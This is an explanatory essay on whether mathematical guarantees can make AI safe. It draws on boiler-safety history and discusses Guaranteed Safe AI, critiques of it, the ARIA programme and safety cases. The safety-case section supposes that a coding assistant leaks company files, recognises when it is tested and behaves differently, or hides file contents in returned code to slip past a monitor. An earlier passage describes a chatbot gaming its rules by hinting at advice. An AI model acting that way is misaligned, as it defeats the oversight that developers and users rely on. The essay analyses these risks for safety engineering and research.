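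Watt's engines used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because the boilers might explode. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, and some of their boilers exploded. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

Engineers added safety valves and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions became more frequent. Leveson says this was because nobody fully understood what went on inside a boiler, and because operators had an incentive to override the safety devices to get more work done. Meanwhile, knowledge of thermodynamics and of steam in the cylinder was growing quickly. The theory LeCun cites explained how much work an engine could do, but people were dying from weak iron, corrosion and careless operation.

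In the United States, the government helped pay for a six-year study of boiler explosions at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. The study disproved several popular theories and recommended rules for building boilers. Congress eventually passed a law in 1852 that reduced accidents on steamboats, but it didn't cover locomotives or factory boilers, which continued to explode. Britain enforced high standards later in the century, and by 1905 it had 14 deaths a year from boiler explosions, compared with 383 in the United States. The American population was about twice as large and the number of boilers may have differed too, but those factors are unlikely to explain a 27-fold difference. Engineers in both countries had access to the same science, so the standards probably explain most of it.

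Much of the knowledge in those standards came from failures. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) describes progress on pressure vessels as largely empirical for decades, with designers and operators learning from accidents. But the standards also drew on a simple piece of mechanics, which gives the stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler:

stress = pressure × radius / thickness

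At a pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, a boiler with a 24-inch radius and quarter-inch walls has a stress of 9,600 pounds per square inch in those walls. If the iron breaks at 48,000, the boiler has a safety factor of five, about what early codes required. This calculation let an inspector reject a thin boiler before anyone lit the fire, and the safety margin allowed for flaws and wear that the calculation left out.

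### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues (2026) also cite steam engines and flight, and they hope for a similar theory of neural networks, which they call learning mechanics. It would derive quantities such as a network's loss and sharpness from a description of how training works, and experiments would test each prediction.

The smallest network with two layers gives an idea of what they have in mind. It computes y = a × b × x, and its task is to reproduce y = s × x. Write w for the product ab, let a and b start out equal, and let the loss be ½(s − w)². If gradient descent takes very small steps, w changes at the rate

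dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

The value of w grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. Starting from w = 0.001, it reaches half its final value at time 1.0 if s is 4, but only at time 3.5 if s is 1. In larger linear networks, with suitable starting weights and data, each pattern in the data follows its own equation of this kind, with s set by the pattern's strength. The network therefore learns strong patterns before weak ones. Ordinary networks often behave similarly, learning simple functions before complex ones.

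Results like this could make training more reliable. They might indicate which patterns a network is likely to have missed when training stops. These may include patterns that matter only in rare cases, since such patterns tend to be weak. Accurate enough predictions of the loss would also help reveal silent bugs in training code, because a slightly higher loss than predicted would be a reason to look for one. Such predictions are some way off, because no theory can yet robustly predict the exponents of scaling laws in realistic settings.

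Sceptics point out that good researchers have tried for decades to find such a theory. Simon and colleagues answer that large networks, which show many of the regularities a theory should explain, are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that established sciences also took decades. They argue that even if AI systems work out the theory first, people will need to understand it themselves to oversee those systems. They also expect learning mechanics to support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the features and algorithms inside a trained network, by stating that field's assumptions precisely and finding out when they hold. These hopes are reasonable, but the main practical successes so far concern the cost and speed of training.

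Even a mature theory of this kind would not address many failures, because it would favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case bounds. Averages are often enough in physics. A boiler bursts because of pressure, for example, which is an average over so many molecules that its random fluctuations are negligible. A network, however, fails on individual inputs, and a theory that correctly predicts 98 per cent accuracy doesn't identify which inputs the network will get wrong. The prediction also depends on the data, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that real data have so far defied simple description. They also expect the theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases.

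The closest equivalent of the boiler formula would be a rule that lets developers reject a bad training plan before spending money on it. µP already does this for one setting. Developers would still need a verifier, a safeguard or a second sensor to handle failures that depend on a single input, such as a network classifying a red light as green.

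## Can guarantees cover general-purpose AI systems?

Verifiers and runtime safeguards work only if people can state exactly what must not happen. Specifying this is much harder for general-purpose AI systems, such as assistants built on large language models, which answer questions on any subject, write software and operate computers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes holding advanced AI to standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants.

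### World model, specification and verifier

A Guaranteed Safe AI system, as they define it, has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

1. a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
2. a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
3. a verifier, which establishes how far the AI satisfies the specification in that world model.

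The world model does the same job as a rocket's equations of motion, but it must cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where the modellers are unsure, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few. The specification should reflect the risks society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier can produce a proof that the AI never violates the specification, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a limit with more computing time.

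Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and automated searches for failures are at levels 4 and 5. They count a guarantee as strong only at level 8 or above, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it has not yet covered. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect and block any it can't prove safe.

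### A function and a chatbot

One of the paper's narrow examples is translating programs from C to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Suppose a C function computes the midpoint of two whole numbers as (a + b) / 2, dropping any fraction. An AI translates it as a + (b − a) / 2, which avoids adding two large numbers.

The specification requires both versions to return the same result for every permitted input. The world model consists of the arithmetic rules of the two languages and the fact that the rest of the program calls the function only with 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ 1 billion. The verifier can then prove that the versions agree, because a is a whole number and adding it before or after dropping the fraction gives the same result. The proof covers about 500 million billion pairs of numbers.

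Without the condition that a ≤ b, the verifier would find a counterexample, such as a = 3 and b = 0. For these inputs the C version returns 1 and the Rust version returns 2, because dropping the fraction from −1.5 leaves −1, and 3 − 1 = 2. If the program sometimes calls the function with a > b, the proof is still valid for the stated world model, but the translation is wrong.

A specification might require that a chatbot never give harmful advice, which Dalrymple and colleagues use as an example of a difficult request. Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine that makes them dizzy. Telling them to stop might save someone who is having an allergic reaction but kill someone with a heart condition. A specification about outcomes would therefore need a world model that includes the user's health and what the user will do next.

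The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A simpler substitute, such as a ban on telling anyone to change a prescription, would block the right answer for the allergic user. A chatbot trained hard to please its users might also learn to hint at the change without recommending it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

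A specification for a whole system is sometimes easier to write than one for its parts. Engineers can define a collision, for example, but not correct recognition of a pedestrian in every possible image. Bad advice is harder to define than a collision because it doesn't correspond to a clear physical event.

### Specifying harm

Guarantees can extend from a midpoint function to a general assistant only if people can specify harm, model the relevant part of the world cautiously enough, and find the proof, and if the system that passes is worth using. In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique that disputes the first three conditions. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replied to him.

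Dickson gives misinformation as an example of a harm that is hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, so a specification can't prevent misinformation just by requiring every statement and image to be authentic. Biological harm can also happen in many ways. A DNA sequence might be the genome of a dangerous virus, or it might do damage only when someone inserts it into a human cell.

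Dickson's objection is stronger against some proposals than others. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers can specify that with a list of forbidden sequences, although the proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. The paper also describes an AI that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below some limit. The objection is much stronger against this second proposal, because a list would not be enough to specify it.

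### Modelling bodies and people

Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to people is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need measurements to start from. In 2024 Google scientists finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

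A conservative model can leave out most of this detail. A boiler inspector can use a short formula to reject a wall that is too thin, without simulating iron atoms. But this works because the inspector knows that thicker walls are safer, and nobody has a comparable formula for judging whether an unfamiliar virus is dangerous.

Omohundro replied that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience and engineers have reliable models built on them. But the paper he co-wrote acknowledges that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone.

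Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general worry about complexity by putting uncertainty into the calculation. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

After 1,000 steps, that is only 37 per cent with ε = 0.001, but 99.9 per cent with ε at one in a million. The proof can't supply ε, so somebody has to establish it separately. By the 3/n rule, showing that the model fails less than once in a million steps takes three million steps without a failure, in conditions like those the AI will face.

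They also argue that an AI dangerous enough to reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a harmful plan needs only one route that works and can be adjusted along the way, while a safety proof has to rule out every harmful route in advance. The AI's predictions also may not be in a form people can check. A better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

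### Finding the proof

Dickson accepts that AI will help people find proofs, but doubts that it will soon help much with modelling and measurement, which human experts have worked on for decades. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human with a doctorate by 2026, and thought this would make many safety applications possible. AI has since written millions of lines of proofs about real software, so the expectation of rapid progress has held up well.

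Making proofs easier to produce doesn't establish which advice is harmful or what a virus does in the body. AI can help with specifications by finding cases where two drafts differ, such as a = 3 and b = 0 for the midpoint function, but people still have to decide which draft they meant. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions as the volume of proofs grows.

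Making software proofs easier to produce doesn't make a language model provable, because verifiers have so far handled only much smaller networks. Omohundro proposes avoiding this problem by designing systems that people can verify. An untrusted AI would supply a program or design with a proof, and a simple trusted checker would accept the program or design only if the proof was correct.

Omohundro's first target is infrastructure rather than the AI's own conduct. He wants software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack and hardware that doesn't leak secrets, so that a hostile AI has less to exploit. This goal is more realistic because proving that a database server withstands every possible request requires a model of only that server and the machine it runs on. To prove that an AI never sends a request that damages anyone else's server, we would need a model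 of every server it might reach, including bugs that nobody has found. An AI could still gather resources outside the secured infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this problem could be huge and called the transition period the time of highest risk.

A valid proof applies to a machine only if the machine matches the design in the proof. Dickson points out that the buyer of a DNA synthesiser can't easily tell whether its circuits match that design or whether someone has added a back door. Ammann lists a version of this problem as needing more research.

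### The price of caution

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things that a person might do and proving safety for all of them. The guarantee then doesn't depend on predicting exactly what the person will do, but a larger set leaves the AI less freedom. Suppose a model of a street allows any pedestrian to step out one metre in front of a car at any moment. Even with instant reactions, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop within a metre only if it is travelling at about 13 km/h or less, so it would have to drive that slowly past everyone on the pavement.

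The same difficulty arises with an assistant. If the model of user behavior allows users to respond to advice in any way, almost any advice could lead to harm. The gatekeeper would then have to block almost all advice, but it would approve an assistant that never answers.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect guarantees to take less work as developers reuse specifications and tools, whereas thorough tests have to be repeated for each new system. That is plausible for translated code, because the proven version can do everything the original does. For a general assistant, guarantees have the further drawback that the gatekeeper blocks some useful answers. Making proofs easier to produce won't recover those answers if the world model is too vague to show that they are safe.

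### A claimed impossibility

A gatekeeper that blocks some safe outputs is sound but incomplete. Agarwal (2026) argues in the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment* that some such limitation is unavoidable, because no procedure for certifying alignment (that an AI behaves as intended) over an unlimited range of inputs can be sound, complete and fast (running in polynomial time).

Part of the argument uses established results. Verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-hard. Rice's theorem shows that, for systems that can carry out any computation, no procedure can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given non-trivial property. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not strictly such systems, because their context and precision are limited. NP-hardness is the relevant obstacle for them.

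The rest of the argument is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, and an aligned system and a misaligned one may give the same outputs on all of them. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that has one weight, θ, and takes an input between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if the input is above θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier that tries no input there can't tell them apart.

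But a verifier could read θ and compare it with 0.05. The proof assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by trying inputs. That is true of a customer who tests a model over the internet, but not of α,β-CROWN, which uses the network's weights. Agarwal also claims that the lack of evidence would remain an obstacle even if NP-hard problems like 3-SAT could be solved quickly. But a verifier that read the weights could then quickly determine whether a ReLU network satisfies a linear property for every input in a box.

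Agarwal's experiment has a similar weakness. Interval arithmetic certified a small network on up to 49 per cent of a square region but failed on 64 per cent and above, though a verifier could split the region and try again. The network was also only 95 per cent accurate, so the property may be false in part of the region.

The NP-hardness result applies to a verifier that must be right about every network anyone might submit. Developers can instead build a system together with its proof and discard any design for which they can't find one. Similarly, no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, but it is easy to prove that a gradient descent loop with ten passes does. Discarding unproven designs gives up completeness, which is compatible with Agarwal's theorem. It remains uncertain whether a system built this way could do the work of a general-purpose assistant.

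### The British programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched. According to Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, the original plan in early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

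The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams across the UK that were to work on guarantees for applications. One team, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

The plan changed in late 2025, when ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for the machine learning part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon. ARIA redirected the money to tools for modelling and proof.

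ARIA later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems because, according to its *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from systems that run behind it, so it is less useful if anyone can run a dangerous model without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

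Eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware in real use. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is accepting further proposals, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026. Teams must state their threat models and assumptions and supply machine-checked proofs of the key security properties, and a separate partner will attack the results. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team.

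This narrower aim has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American defence research programme in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a piloted helicopter. ARIA's change of direction is close to what Omohundro recommended. ARIA's reasons concern the pace of progress and international politics, so the change isn't evidence that gatekeepers for general-purpose AI can't work. But the first results from ARIA's programme will mostly concern software security rather than how AI behaves.

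### Safety cases

When engineers cannot prove a whole claim, they can combine proofs with tests and other evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries already use such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

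A safety case can also address whether the specification was the right one. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Proving that a chatbot never mentions prescriptions would be verification, while assessing whether it serves patients well would be validation.

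Dalrymple and colleagues also want safety cases, provided they contain quantitative guarantees. They accept tests as evidence, but in one example they infer too much. They suggest that a car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles, whereas the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of three failures per million miles.

For an AI example, take an assistant that writes code for a company inside a sandbox, which restricts what it can connect to. The developers claim that it will almost never leak the company's files, and they offer four pieces of evidence:

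- a proof that the sandbox's code allows connections only to listed addresses;
- a check that the installed sandbox is the version in the proof;
- a test of 10,000 sessions in which the assistant never tried to send files through a listed address;
- a test in which a monitor caught all 100 leaks that testers attempted.

By the 3/n rule, the assistant attempts a leak in at most 0.03 per cent of sessions, and the monitor misses at most 3 per cent of attempts. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 9 leaks per million sessions. This assumes that the assistant's own attempts would be as easy to catch as the testers'. If the monitor missed all of them, the limit would be 300 per million.

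A critic can refute this case without waiting for a leak, by showing that the claim could be false even if all the evidence is true. For example, the assistant might recognise when it is being tested and behave differently, which Dalrymple and colleagues raise as a possible weakness of testing in general. The critic could also find a way to leak data that the developers overlooked, such as hiding file contents in the code that the assistant returns. If the company has replaced the model since the tests, the evidence is about a different system.

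Experience can also refute the case. One leak in the first 100,000 sessions would be weak evidence against it, because a rate of 9 per million sessions makes at least one leak more likely than not. Five leaks would be strong evidence, since the chance of five or more at that rate is only about one in 400. The proof rules out any connection to an unlisted address, so a single one would immediately refute part of the argument. It would mean that either one of the proof's assumptions is false or the installed sandbox isn't the one in the proof.

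Developers should therefore state beforehand which findings would make them withdraw a safety claim. Otherwise, a safety case can become a defense of a decision that people have already made. Agarwal similarly recommends that anyone who claims an AI is safe should specify what the guarantee covers and what it leaves out.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They missed the probable cause of the fire, fuel reaching a very hot pipe.
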